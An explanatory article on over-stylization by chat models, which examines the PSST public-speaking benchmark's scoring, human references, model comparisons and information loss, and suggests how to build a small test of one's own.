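# Over-stylization by instruction-tuned chat models

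## What over-stylization is

Over-stylization is a language model's overuse of a requested style. When asked for a speech, a dialect or a playful character, the model uses rhetorical questions, slang or jokes more often, or in a stronger form, than people do when they speak or write that way. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the term in *PSST*, which introduces Public-Speaking Style Transfer, a test in which models turn news reports, encyclopedia articles and research abstracts into speeches.

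The human example in the comparison is a TED talk that begins, "Today, I'm going to talk to you about sketching electronics." The speaker then gives her profession and explains why building circuit boards is slow and expensive. She speaks five sentences before asking the audience a question. The occasion did not require a formal style. According to High-Low Tech's *Leah’s talk on “Sketching Electronics” is up on the TED.com site*, Leah Buechley gave the talk in New York in November 2011, at an event for 300 school pupils. The talk does use some rhetorical devices. It has four questions, including "Pretty cool, huh?", and many of its sentences begin with "so".

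GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, turned a Reuters report on trade talks between the United States, Canada and Mexico into a speech that opens with "Ladies and gentlemen, I come before you today with urgent news". The speech closes with several appeals that are not in the report, such as "let us stay vigilant". Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, turned an encyclopedia article on the genetic code into a speech that also opens with "Ladies and gentlemen" and inflates its description of the code to "the fundamental language of life". The rest follows the article almost sentence by sentence, with an occasional "But how does it work?" Sun and colleagues print both speeches to illustrate a different problem, which is that each omits a fact from its source. The trade speech, for instance, leaves out the day the talks ended.

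Other examples in the same appendix use these devices much more heavily. One GPT-3.5 speech, based on news about companies that opposed the Trump administration on transgender policy, contains five questions, four uses of "my friends" and eight clauses beginning "let us", even in the shortened version printed there. Sun and colleagues single out a GPT-3.5 rewrite of a pure mathematics abstract as exaggerated. It has seven comparisons using the word "like", including a treasure chest, a jackpot and "a symphony of algebraic harmony". Speakers normally use comparisons to make hard ideas easier to understand, but the symphony comparison seems to explain nothing about algebra.

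These few texts illustrate the complaint, but the researchers picked them, they cover different subjects, and no person wrote a speech from the Reuters report to compare with the model's. Finding out how common the problem is, and in which models, requires scoring many texts.

A more exact definition needs a few terms. The *devices* of a style are the features by which people recognise it, such as direct address in a speech or dropped letters in a written dialect. *Style strength* is a score for how much of a given style a text shows. The *human reference* is the body of human writing or speech with which someone compares the model's text, and the *excess* is the difference between the two:

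excess = style strength of the model's text − style strength of the human reference

A model over-stylizes when the excess is clearly above zero for the style the user requested. Both frequency and intensity count, so a speech with one metaphor can be overdone if the metaphor is extravagant enough.

### How a model comes to take orders about style

Developers first train a language model only to continue text. The result, called a *base model*, makes a poor assistant because it treats a request such as "make this captivating" as more text to continue. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties.

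*Instruction tuning* changes that. Developers train the base model further on examples of requests together with good responses, until it carries out requests instead of extending them. A stage of training on human preferences usually follows. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give answers a score, so that the answer people chose tends to score higher. In the most common version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

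P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chat model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Any score used this way is a *reward signal*, whether it comes from human choices, another model or a check that a sum is right. The term "instruction-tuned" commonly includes models that have also gone through preference training.

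Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, so it is an obvious place to look for the origin of over-stylization. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a speech's score stops rising once it has enough rhetorical questions, but whether the score does keep rising has to be tested.

A *style instruction* is the part of a prompt that specifies how to write. A user can include one in a request, but a company that builds a product on a model more often puts it in the *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that applies to the whole conversation. For example, ChatGPT users who picked the "Nerdy" personality from a menu gave the model a style instruction they hadn't written. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes from the system prompt for Nerdy, which begins "You are an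 unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and later requires "playful use of language".

Turning an existing text into a speech is a case of *style transfer*, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. The task is older than chatbots. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) gives the example of rewriting the formal sentence "Please, let us know of your needs" as "What do you want?" It counts a transfer as successful if the output differs in style from the source, preserves its content, and reads as if a person wrote it. An over-stylized speech easily achieves a new style and may preserve the content, though the trade speech did not quite do so. But it does not read like a person's work, and a test that checks only for the new style will miss this failure.

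Some styles are easier to define than others. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) includes styles such as politeness, humour, simplicity and the manner of a particular author. Much of the older research was on single sentences, which leave little room for stylistic devices to accumulate, unlike a speech of several hundred words.

### What it is not

Complaints that a model's writing sounds artificial often run several problems together, and they have different remedies.

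A model's *default style* is how it writes when nobody has requested a style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as polished and hedging, with affirming phrases and a very regular structure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), on the company's published rules for model behaviour, treats tone and style as defaults that represent a best guess and apply until a user or developer changes them. Over-stylization occurs only after someone has requested a style. In practice, the two mix. When a model is asked to write a speech, the tidy paragraphs may come from the default and the "my friends" from the request. Having the same model write on the same subject without the style instruction helps separate them. The default can also persist when a model plays a role. *ANIMASK* (2026),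 a study in which models play characters from books and scripts, tries to separate how an assigned persona changes a character's decisions from what the model would have done anyway.

A model can also fail to adopt the style at all. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers gave twelve models a 50- or 300-word snippet of an author's prose and told them to mimic it. The imitations were underwhelming. On a single scale of style strength, this is the opposite of over-stylization, with an excess below zero. But a style has many devices, and one text can miss some and overdo others. An imitation of a novelist might repeat a favourite phrase on every page and get sentence length wrong throughout. Such errors can offset each other in an overall score, so a score near zero is weak evidence of a good imitation.

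Over-stylization also includes style in the wrong place. *PersonaArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, has a character called Henry Long, a pragmatic supermarket owner who is discussing tyres in a service waiting room. The model playing him talks in abstract, literary language that nobody requested. A reader might well call this "too poetic", but telling the model to tone down Henry's style wouldn't fix the problem, because the model isn't using Henry's style. Style is also misplaced when a model picks up a habit under one personality and then shows it to users who never selected that personality. OpenAI found this with metaphors about goblins, which the Nerdy personality had encouraged.

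Some cases are borderline. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examines how models revise personal stories. In one story, the narrator sees that a stranger online has taken the name "disgusting trash" and writes "I became worried". Anthropic's model Claude, instructed to preserve the writer's voice, wrote "Something inside me shifted", and a little later "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." The revision is plainly more stylized than the original, but the dramatic fragments don't exaggerate anything the narrator does, so it seems more accurate to say that the model added a literary style of its own.

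### Why "too much" needs a human reference

How many rhetorical questions are too many depends on the situation. "Wouldn't that be so cool" suits a talk to teenagers but would be startling in a research abstract. Linguists call a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation a *register*, and Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that any general comparison of human and model language will miss what is specific to each register. They therefore use separate collections of human language for conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. The choice of human reference matters just as much for speeches. Eight clauses of "let us" look odd beside a TED talk but rather less odd beside a campaign rally speech, so whether a text seems excessive may depend on which human speeches it is compared with.

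People also differ in style within a register. Some human speakers are florid, so a model's speech may be more stylized than the average human speech and still fall well inside the human range. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for this by dividing the gap between model and human text by a measure of how much two consecutive passages of human text differ. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly measure the distance between two samples drawn from the same human collection to find how large a distance chance alone would produce. A model's distance from the human texts is meaningful only if it is larger than that.

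The human average can be a poor baseline when a prompt asks for something better than average. One prompt in PSST requests "a speech that would captivate an audience", which most speeches do not do. A user who asks for this may want more vividness than the average speaker manages, and a model that delivers it has arguably done what the user asked. Its style can therefore exceed the human average without being a fault. Sun and colleagues tend to describe the models' stronger style as a departure from human preferences, but the people who checked their style scores ranked texts by how strong the style was and did not say which speech they would rather hear. To find out whether the extra style is unwelcome, researchers would have to ask listeners or use a reference that fits the request, such as speeches that audiences admired.

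### Who runs into it

The problem is most public in speeches. Mike Reader, a Labour member of the British parliament, told PoliticsHome that many members use tools like ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches. His office plays "ChatGPT Bingo" with the results, and the giveaway is the opening "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome searched the parliamentary record and found the phrase 601 times in 2025 up to the time of writing, compared with 227 in the same period of 2023. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative, complained in the Commons that the phrase was an Americanism. The 2023 count suggests otherwise, since the phrase was already in use at Westminster before it became more frequent. The figures don't prove that chatbots caused the increase, because the 2024 election also brought in many new members, who may use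 stock openings for other reasons.

Companies that give a chatbot a personality or brand voice have a different problem. A customer reads one reply after another, and a joke that works once can grate by the tenth message. The makers of companion apps and game characters have the same problem, and they cannot edit each reply before it goes out, as a speechwriter can.

Over-stylization makes simulations less accurate when researchers use models to simulate people. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers read answers from simulated people with Down syndrome and found them too long and relentlessly cheerful. One caregiver said that people with Down syndrome are "not always happy"; another thought a real answer might be closer to "yeah, I like gym, I play soccer". The caregivers were objecting to caricature, an imitation that exaggerates the traits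 by which people recognise its subject. A researcher who has no caregivers to consult may mistake the cheerfulness for a finding about people with Down syndrome.

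## Scoring style against human writing

To measure how much a model overdoes a style, researchers need a score that works on both human and model speeches. Style transfer research usually uses a classifier that sorts texts by style, which is little help in measuring how strong the style is, so Sun and colleagues built a graded score for PSST.

### How PSST scores a speech

They began with seven features that the literature associates with public speaking: interactivity, emotionality, vividness, filler words, ambiguity, abbreviations and informal vocabulary. Three annotators read 300 sentences from TED talks, political speeches, academic presentations and lectures. For each sentence, they ticked every feature they found and chose the one that most strongly marked it as public speaking. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and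 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Four features stood out: interactivity, emotionality, vividness and filler words. Sun and colleagues then merged the filler words with the three weaker features, which often turned up in the same sentences, and called the result orality. That left four dimensions:

- *Interactivity* covers questions to the audience, invitations to reflect, imagined scenarios and calls to action.
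- *Vividness* covers analogies, metaphors and examples that make hard material easier to follow.
- *Emotionality* is the expression of feelings and opinions that suit the subject.
- *Orality* is how well the wording suits speech, with fillers, contractions, simple words and short sentences.

The merger is a little odd, since the annotators' instructions linked ambiguity to complex and wordy language, and orality rewards the opposite.

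Sun and colleagues then trained models to recognise degrees of each dimension. To make the training data, they gave GPT-3.5 sentences from formal texts and told it to write five versions of each, with the same meaning but steadily more of one dimension, labelled 1 to 5. This produced nearly 8,000 training items per dimension. They trained a separate copy of TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on each dimension's items to predict the label from the sentence.

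A speech has many sentences, so the method slides windows of one, two, three and four consecutive sentences along the text and scores each window. If m₁ is the average score of all the one-sentence windows, m₂ that of all the two-sentence windows, and so on, then

passage score = 20 × (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄) / 4

Multiplying by 20 turns the 1–5 scale into one that runs from 20 to 100. A text with no trace of the style therefore scores about 20, not 0.

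This example uses invented scores for an invented four-sentence passage: "Have you ever wondered why bread rises? Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough. It gives off carbon dioxide. The gas stretches the dough into bubbles." The interactivity scorer gives the question 4 and each plain sentence 1. Longer windows containing the question score lower than the question alone because the plain sentences dilute it.

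| Window length | Scores of the windows | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 sentences | 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 |
| 3 sentences | 2.5, 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 sentences | 2 | 2.00 |

The four averages have a mean of 1.79, which gives a passage score of 35.8.

If the question moves to second place and windows of a given length that contain it still get the same score, the passage score rises to 42.9, because two of the three pairs and both triples now include the question. The text is no more interactive than before, but sentences in the middle fall into more windows than those at the ends. This hardly matters in a speech of forty sentences, but it could distort the score of a four-sentence chatbot reply.

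Averaging also means that one absurd metaphor among forty plain sentences barely changes the score, though it may be the only thing a listener remembers. Sun and colleagues partly address this by also dividing the series of window scores into five segments and averaging each one separately. In the human talks, interactivity and orality stay fairly level throughout, but are slightly higher at the opening and close.

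### Agreement with human rankings

To check the scorer, Sun and colleagues collected 100 sets of four speeches, with different models writing the speeches in each set. Three graduate students ranked each set by style strength on every dimension. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four texts, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

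The scorer's correlation with the students, multiplied by 100, averaged 78.8. If it was calculated separately for each set, that is equivalent to about one pair of adjacent items being in the wrong order per set. The correlation was highest for vividness (84.5) and lowest for orality (72.9). Sun and colleagues also asked Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, to rate whole speeches directly. Its correlation averaged 43.0 and was only 14.0 for orality.

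This is good evidence that the scorer can put model-written speeches in order. It is less good evidence against large models as judges, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and had to rate all four dimensions of a long text at once. Later models don't necessarily solve the problem, though. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, tested Llama 3 70B on six collections of rewritten sentences. Its ratings of style strength correlated with people's at between 0.25 and 0.63, depending on the collection. (These are ordinary correlations between ratings, so they do not line up exactly with the PSST figures.)

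The questionnaire also listed thought-provoking questions, personal reflection, hypothetical scenarios and calls to action as things for the students to look for. The prompt for GPT-3.5 lists nearly the same devices, so some of the agreement between the students and the scorer must come from this overlap. A listener without the list might find a quiet, well-told story more engaging than three questions in a row.

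More seriously, none of the 400 speeches was by a person. The study mainly compares models with human speakers, but nobody checked that the scorer treats the two alike. Pauli and colleagues show how much the choice of test texts can matter, although their example concerns content, not style. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, had an average correlation of 0.57 with human judgments of how well existing systems preserved a text's content. On a new test set with deliberate errors and larger changes of style, the correlation was −0.17.

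*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on style. It tests how often different measures correctly pick which of two texts is closer in style to a third. Two learned measures were right 91 and 93 percent of the time when the wrong text was a different kind of writing, such as a news report instead of a food review. They fell to about 67 percent when the wrong text was the same kind of writing by another person. When a language model had written both texts, and had seen a sample of the author's prose for only one of them, the measures were right 56 and 58 percent of the time, against 50 for guessing. This last task may not always have a right answer, since the model may have imitated the author badly. But a measure that does well on human writing still needs testing on model writing before anyone trusts it there,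 and PSST's scorer likewise needs testing on human writing.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a gap. If the scorer doubled every difference near the top of the scale, the ranking and the 78.8 correlation would not change. An excess of 20 points therefore probably sounds larger to a listener than one of 5, but there is no reason to think it sounds four times as large.

### Which people to compare with

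Sun and colleagues scored three kinds of human speech, along with their source texts and GPT-3.5 paraphrases of those sources. The paraphrases are there to show what the model changes when nobody asks it for a speech. These are the averages for texts of about 800 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one:

| Text | Interactivity | Vividness | Emotionality | Orality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.4 | 51.5 |
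| Political speeches | 47.6 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 45.9 |
| Lectures | 29.7 | 33.8 | 29.7 | 33.6 |
| Source texts | 23.5 | 28.8 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 27.2 | 34.9 | 31.4 | 20.9 |

A model's speech that scores 50 for vividness would be 7.3 points above TED talks and 16.2 above lectures, but 4.9 below political speeches, so whether it counts as too vivid or too plain depends on the reference genre. Political speeches are not more stylized on every dimension, since they score below TED talks on orality. Length matters much less than genre. The TED averages differ by less than three points on every dimension between talks of about 400 tokens and those of about 1,200.

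Sun and colleagues mostly use TED talks as the standard. That is reasonable for a speech meant to explain something to the public, but TED talks vary widely. *Narrative discourse in TED Talks* (2022), a linguistic analysis of 2,483 talks, classified about 10 percent of them as narrative. The average talk was closer to academic prose, and talks on "soft" disciplines were closer to storytelling than the rest. A model's speech about algebra should be compared with talks about mathematics rather than with an average that includes personal stories.

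The TED talks also differ in content from the texts the models had to rewrite. TED speakers choose subjects they know and can describe what it was like to work on them. The models have to turn a Reuters report or the abstract of a mathematics paper into a speech. They have no experience to draw on, so they may use stock appeals where a TED speaker would tell a story. A person given the same abstract might do so too. Without human speeches written from the same sources, nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the assignment.

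TED's orality score of 51.5 is also hard to interpret, because the TED text that researchers use usually comes from subtitles. *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (2015) notes that subtitles are edited and rephrased to some extent, and that the speakers have probably prepared their words carefully. If editors remove "um" and false starts, the talks were more oral as delivered than the score suggests, and comparing the model with the subtitles overstates its excess orality. Given that editing and preparation, it is surprising that the lectures score so far below TED on orality. They come from the website of one psychology course at the University of Idaho, so their low scores may reflect one teacher's manner or a tidy transcript.

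*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* avoids the mismatch of content by cutting a human text in two, giving a model the first 500 words to continue "in the same manner and style", and comparing the continuation with what the person wrote next. This holds author, subject and genre constant. However, the second halves of the human texts were on average somewhat more informational and less conversational than the first, so a writer's opening is an imperfect guide to the rest. The design also tests whether a model can continue a style it has been shown, whereas most users only name the style they want.

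### What a high score rewards

PSST's whole scale depends on GPT-3.5. A score near 100 means that a text resembles what GPT-3.5 writes when told to maximize the style. When GPT-3.5 writes a speech, it may use the same phrases and score high partly for that reason, while a human speaker who holds an audience with dry understatement will score low. The dependence on GPT-3.5 matters for the comparison between models, where GPT-3.5 has the largest excess by a wide margin.

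In the table, the GPT-3.5 paraphrases score higher than real lectures on both vividness and emotionality. The emotionality result is hard to believe, because the paraphrases are reworded encyclopedia articles and research abstracts, while the lectures are a teacher talking to a class. The lecturer may have been very dull, but the scorer may also be counting GPT-3.5's ordinary vocabulary as style.

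Research on models as judges gives some idea of how large such an effect could be. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by larger ones, then had the larger ones judge the results. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and judges, each judge gave the model trained on its own answers a win rate above the average of the two judges' figures, by 24 percent for one small model and 28 percent for the other. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the effect was close to zero, so a shared origin can inflate scores a good deal but doesn't always. The result is only an analogy, because these judges chose the better answer, while PSST's scorer estimates strength.

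Another possibility is that models prefer model-written prose in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models, including GPT-3.5, chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. For products, the models picked the model-written text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. But they showed no detectable extra preference for their own text (the pooled estimate was 1.9 points, with a margin of error that included zero). By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model judging medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the answers were anonymous.

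If the PSST scorer favours GPT-3.5 in particular, its ranking of models is suspect. If it favours model prose generally, the ranking can still be right, but every model's excess over TED is too large. The students' rankings are some evidence against a bias towards GPT-3.5 alone, since they agreed with the scorer across 100 sets. In the one example that Sun and colleagues print, people also found the GPT-3.5 speech more interactive than a Llama 2 speech on the same news. The validation didn't test for a general bias towards model prose, though putting a TED talk into each set of four would have done so with little extra work.

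The four dimensions are also less separate than they look, so a model that exceeds TED on all four has not failed four independent tests. The vividness prompt for GPT-3.5 includes the instruction to "foster active participation and dialogue among the audience", which also appears in the interactivity prompt and seems to belong there. The prompts for emotionality and orality set no limit on length, so the stronger examples may also be longer, and the scorer may have learned to use length as a signal.

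Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't penalise exaggeration, so a wildly overdone description can score higher for vividness or orality. This is less of a problem for measuring over-stylization, because an exaggerated text should score high, and comparison with the human reference then shows that the score is too high. It becomes a problem if someone treats the score as a grade. The prompts for GPT-3.5 encourage this by reserving a 5 for sentences that are "exceptionally well-crafted" and beyond improvement. On this scale, the most stylized sentence counts as the best, and a developer who trained a model to raise its score would get more over-stylization.

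### A test of one's own

A small test can show whether a model overuses a particular style while avoiding most of these problems. A few dozen texts each from the model and from human writers are enough to reveal a large excess, but not a subtle one.

1. **Collect human texts of the same genre and length, from more than one source.** For a company's after-dinner speeches, that could mean speeches from past dinners and a published collection. Best of all is to give a few people the same brief as the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends this for human baselines in general, with the same instructions, response format and tools on both sides.

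2. **Generate the model's texts with the real prompt, and again without the style instruction.** The plain versions show the default style, as PSST's paraphrases do.

3. **Choose several devices to count before reading the results.** One device can mislead. Leah Buechley's TED talk has about ten questions per thousand words. A Llama 3 70B speech on commutative algebra, also in the PSST appendix, has between eight and nine, so by that count it is perfectly normal. It also contains "Boom!", "Wow!" and "But wait - there's more!" It has twelve exclamation marks in all, and the talk has none. Even that comparison is unfair, because whoever transcribed the talk chose its punctuation. With transcripts it is safer to count words and phrases.

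4. **Add a learned score, preferably from a model unrelated to the one under test.** Jangra and colleagues found that combining different kinds of measure worked better than relying on any single one. If a chat model acts as judge, give it human examples to compare with. In *RAVEL* (2026), a test of writing tasks, a good reference text did more than a rubric to bring a model judge into line with human ratings. Show each pair of texts in both orders as well. In the typical run that Żatuchin examined, the order alone decided 40 percent of the items. Long texts need extra care, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges' bias towards their own output grew with length on two of its tests.

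5. **Calculate the excess against each reference separately, and compare it with the spread among the human texts.** An excess of 7.3 points is unremarkable if human speeches typically differ from their average by 10, and large if they differ by 3. The standard deviation is the right yardstick for this. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* divides by a standard error, which shrinks as the collection grows, so its figures are hard to compare with those from a collection of another size.

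6. **Have people read the texts without knowing who wrote them.** Mix human and model texts, remove giveaways such as leftover formatting, and use at least three readers so that their agreement can be checked. Ask them which text has more of the style and, as a separate question, which one they would rather hear.

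## Comparing models given the same request

Sun and colleagues gave six models the same 120 texts to turn into speeches: 40 Reuters news reports, 40 research abstracts and 40 encyclopedia articles, each about 800 tokens long. The models were GPT-3.5 and five chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from Llama, Meta's openly available family. The human reference was 99 TED talks of similar length. All six models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

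The short prompts give almost no guidance on how to write. One reads, "Convert the tone of the text to be more suitable for delivering a speech." But four of the six wordings ask for more than an ordinary speech, with words such as "captivate", "attractive" and "compelling". Sun and colleagues report one set of scores for all the wordings, so the scores don't show how much of the excess those words caused.

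These are the average scores, with the excess over TED (calculated before rounding) in brackets:

| Speaker | Interactivity | Vividness | Emotionality | Orality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6 (+10.5) | 51.0 (+8.3) | 49.7 (+7.3) | 63.9 (+12.4) |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.4 (+13.3) | 52.6 (+9.9) | 50.9 (+8.6) | 65.5 (+14.0) |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.5 (+8.4) | 47.9 (+5.3) | 46.9 (+4.5) | 63.1 (+11.6) |
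| Llama 3 8B | 51.2 (+10.1) | 51.0 (+8.3) | 50.4 (+8.1) | 63.3 (+11.8) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.0 (+6.9) | 48.1 (+5.4) | 48.3 (+5.9) | 63.4 (+11.9) |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2 (+28.1) | 71.4 (+28.7) | 68.8 (+26.4) | 79.7 (+28.2) |

Every model scores above TED on every dimension, the Llama models by 4 to 14 points and GPT-3.5 by about 28. TED talks are 17.6 points more interactive than the source texts, so GPT-3.5 moved about 2.6 times as far from the source as it needed to, and Llama 3 70B about 1.4 times.

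Some of GPT-3.5's lead may be an artefact, because the scorer learned to recognize style from GPT-3.5's own sentences. GPT-3.5's paraphrases give a rough estimate of this effect. They scored at most 6 points above their sources, so its everyday vocabulary can hardly account for a 20-point lead over Llama 3 70B. Its stock phrases for speeches could raise its score by more, though.

The smaller excesses are harder to judge. Sun and colleagues report averages but not how much the TED talks vary, so a 5-point excess may be no more than the usual difference between speakers.

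### Against politicians and lecturers

TED is only one possible reference. The same two models look quite different beside the other human speeches that Sun and colleagues scored:

| Excess | Interactivity | Vividness | Emotionality | Orality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B over political speeches | +0.4 | −6.8 | −5.3 | +17.5 |
| Llama 3 70B over lectures | +18.3 | +14.3 | +18.6 | +29.8 |
| GPT-3.5 over political speeches | +21.7 | +16.5 | +15.2 | +33.7 |
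| GPT-3.5 over lectures | +39.5 | +37.6 | +39.1 | +46.1 |

Llama 3 70B is about as interactive as politicians, and all five Llama models score below political speeches on vividness and emotionality. GPT-3.5 still scores far above every group of human speakers, so the evidence that it over-stylizes doesn't depend on comparing it with TED talks.

Orality is the exception for the Llama models. They score too high on it whichever reference is used, and the excess is larger when the reference is political speeches, which are less oral than TED talks. This is the most consistent result for Llama, but the scorer agreed with human readers less on orality than on any other dimension, and editors may have removed fillers from the TED transcripts.

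None of the three references suits all the source texts. A speech about trade talks should be compared with political speeches, while one about the genetic code is closer to a lecture or a TED talk. Scoring the news reports, abstracts and encyclopedia articles separately would make the comparison fairer.

### Newer and larger Llama models

Sun and colleagues conclude that the Llama 3 models come closer to human speakers than the Llama 2 models. With the short prompts, however, the average excess over TED across the four dimensions is 9.6 points for both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, 7.4 for Llama 2 70B, and 7.5 for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B is closer to TED than Llama 2 70B only with longer prompts that also warn against overdoing the style.

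Model size has no consistent effect either. Llama 2 13B is more stylized than the 7B version on all four dimensions, and the 70B version is less stylized than both. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with texts of about 400 and 1,200 tokens, and the three models ranked in the same order on every dimension both times. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of texts, but the repeated tests don't explain why the 13B model is the most stylized. In the Llama 3 pair, the larger model is less stylized on three dimensions and equal on orality.

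GPT-3.5's excess over TED stayed between 23 and 33 points at all three lengths.

### Where the style falls in a speech

Across the five segments of each speech, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B scored higher on interactivity and orality at the start and end than in the middle, a pattern that an overall average would hide. The rise at the ends was much smaller in TED talks. Llama 3 70B's speech on the genetic code fits the models' pattern, as it opens with "Ladies and gentlemen" and then closely rewords the article.

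Where the interactivity is concentrated in such a speech affects how much of it an editor has to change. Suppose its five segments score 60, 41, 39, 41 and 59 for interactivity. These invented scores average 48, the same as Llama 3 70B's, but the middle of the speech is no more interactive than a TED talk, so the editor would only need to rewrite the opening and close. If every segment scored 48, the editor would need to make light cuts throughout.

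Sun and colleagues guess that the cause may be that models inherently tend to focus on the beginning and end of long texts, or that they are "lazy". The study tests neither idea. If a model neglects the middle of its source, most of the facts missing from the speech should come from there, but if it saves effort by adding a rousing opening and close to a light paraphrase, the speech should keep the facts from the middle. Someone could check this by marking where each missing fact appeared in the source.

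Another, less interesting explanation is that greetings and appeals belong in the openings and closings of speeches, and the models have learned this convention too well. The results at other lengths don't settle whether this is right. If much of the style were in an opening and closing of fixed length, the excess would be larger in shorter texts. This is true of orality for all five Llama models, whose excess is larger in 400-token texts than in 800-token ones. But every model's excess in interactivity is largest in the longest texts.

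### Facts that go missing

The speeches also lose information. To measure how much, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write twenty multiple-choice questions about each source text. Ten covered facts stated in the text and ten covered its logic, such as what caused an event or who is speaking. Llama 3 8B then answered the questions using only the speech, with "Unanswerable" as one of the four options. If it got fewer right than it did with the source text, the speech had presumably left something out.

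The test seems sound. Sun and colleagues checked 100 questions that the model had answered correctly from the source but wrongly from a speech, and for 87 of them the speech lacked the relevant information. The spoken style didn't confuse the model. When GPT-4 wrote new questions from the speeches, it answered 98 percent of them correctly.

These are the results for 800-token texts, with each text's style score averaged over the four dimensions:

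| Text | Average style score | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | 24.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 28.6 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3 70B speeches | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama 2 70B speeches | 51.9 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 7B speeches | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3 8B speeches | 54.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-3.5 speeches | 72.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 13B speeches | 55.8 | 64.5 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger style obscures more of the content. The comparison between Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 supports this, but other comparisons don't. Llama 2 13B's style is 16 points milder than GPT-3.5's, yet it loses slightly more accuracy. The two 70B models have the same average style score but differ by 8 points in accuracy, so milder style doesn't explain why Llama 3 70B is better at keeping facts.

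Source length has a clearer effect. GPT-3.5's accuracy falls from 79.8 percent with 400-token sources to 65.5 with 800 and 59.5 with 1,200, while its average style score stays between 69 and 73. The paraphrases also get worse as the sources get longer. Models may be shortening long texts when they rewrite them. If so, a user who needs the facts would do better to turn a long report into a speech one part at a time.

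Not every omission is a mistake. A person turning a Reuters report into a speech would leave things out on purpose, and listeners might not miss the day the trade talks ended, but the questions give equal weight to that day and the subject of the talks. Nobody wrote human speeches from these sources, so there is no human baseline for how much is normally lost. Some omissions are plainly harmful, however. In one example, the speech replaces a detailed description of key steps with vague statements, which would defeat the purpose of a talk meant to explain them.

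### Speeches by newer models

Nobody has published a repetition of PSST on models from 2025 or 2026, so there is no current ranking to compare with the old one. The closest work is a pilot study of a single rhetorical device, epanorthosis, which means correcting oneself. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counts its emphatic form in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest). In this form, the writer denies one thing in order to assert something grander, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences."

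The prompts asked for texts in eight genres and never mentioned the device. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words. In the human speeches, which include addresses by Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, it appeared 14.9 times per 10,000 words. Haiku used it about as often as the human speakers, at 15 times, while Sonnet used it 37 times and Opus 46.

The differences between genres are more informative than the total. In encyclopedia articles, people and models used the device at similarly low rates, 1.2 and 1.4 times per 10,000 words. Both used it more in speeches, but the models' rate rose about twice as much. The models seem to have associated the device with speeches, which it suits, and then overused it there. A general habit would have shown up in the encyclopedia articles too. In informal answers to questions, the models used it only 1.3 times per 10,000 words,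 against 8.2 for people.

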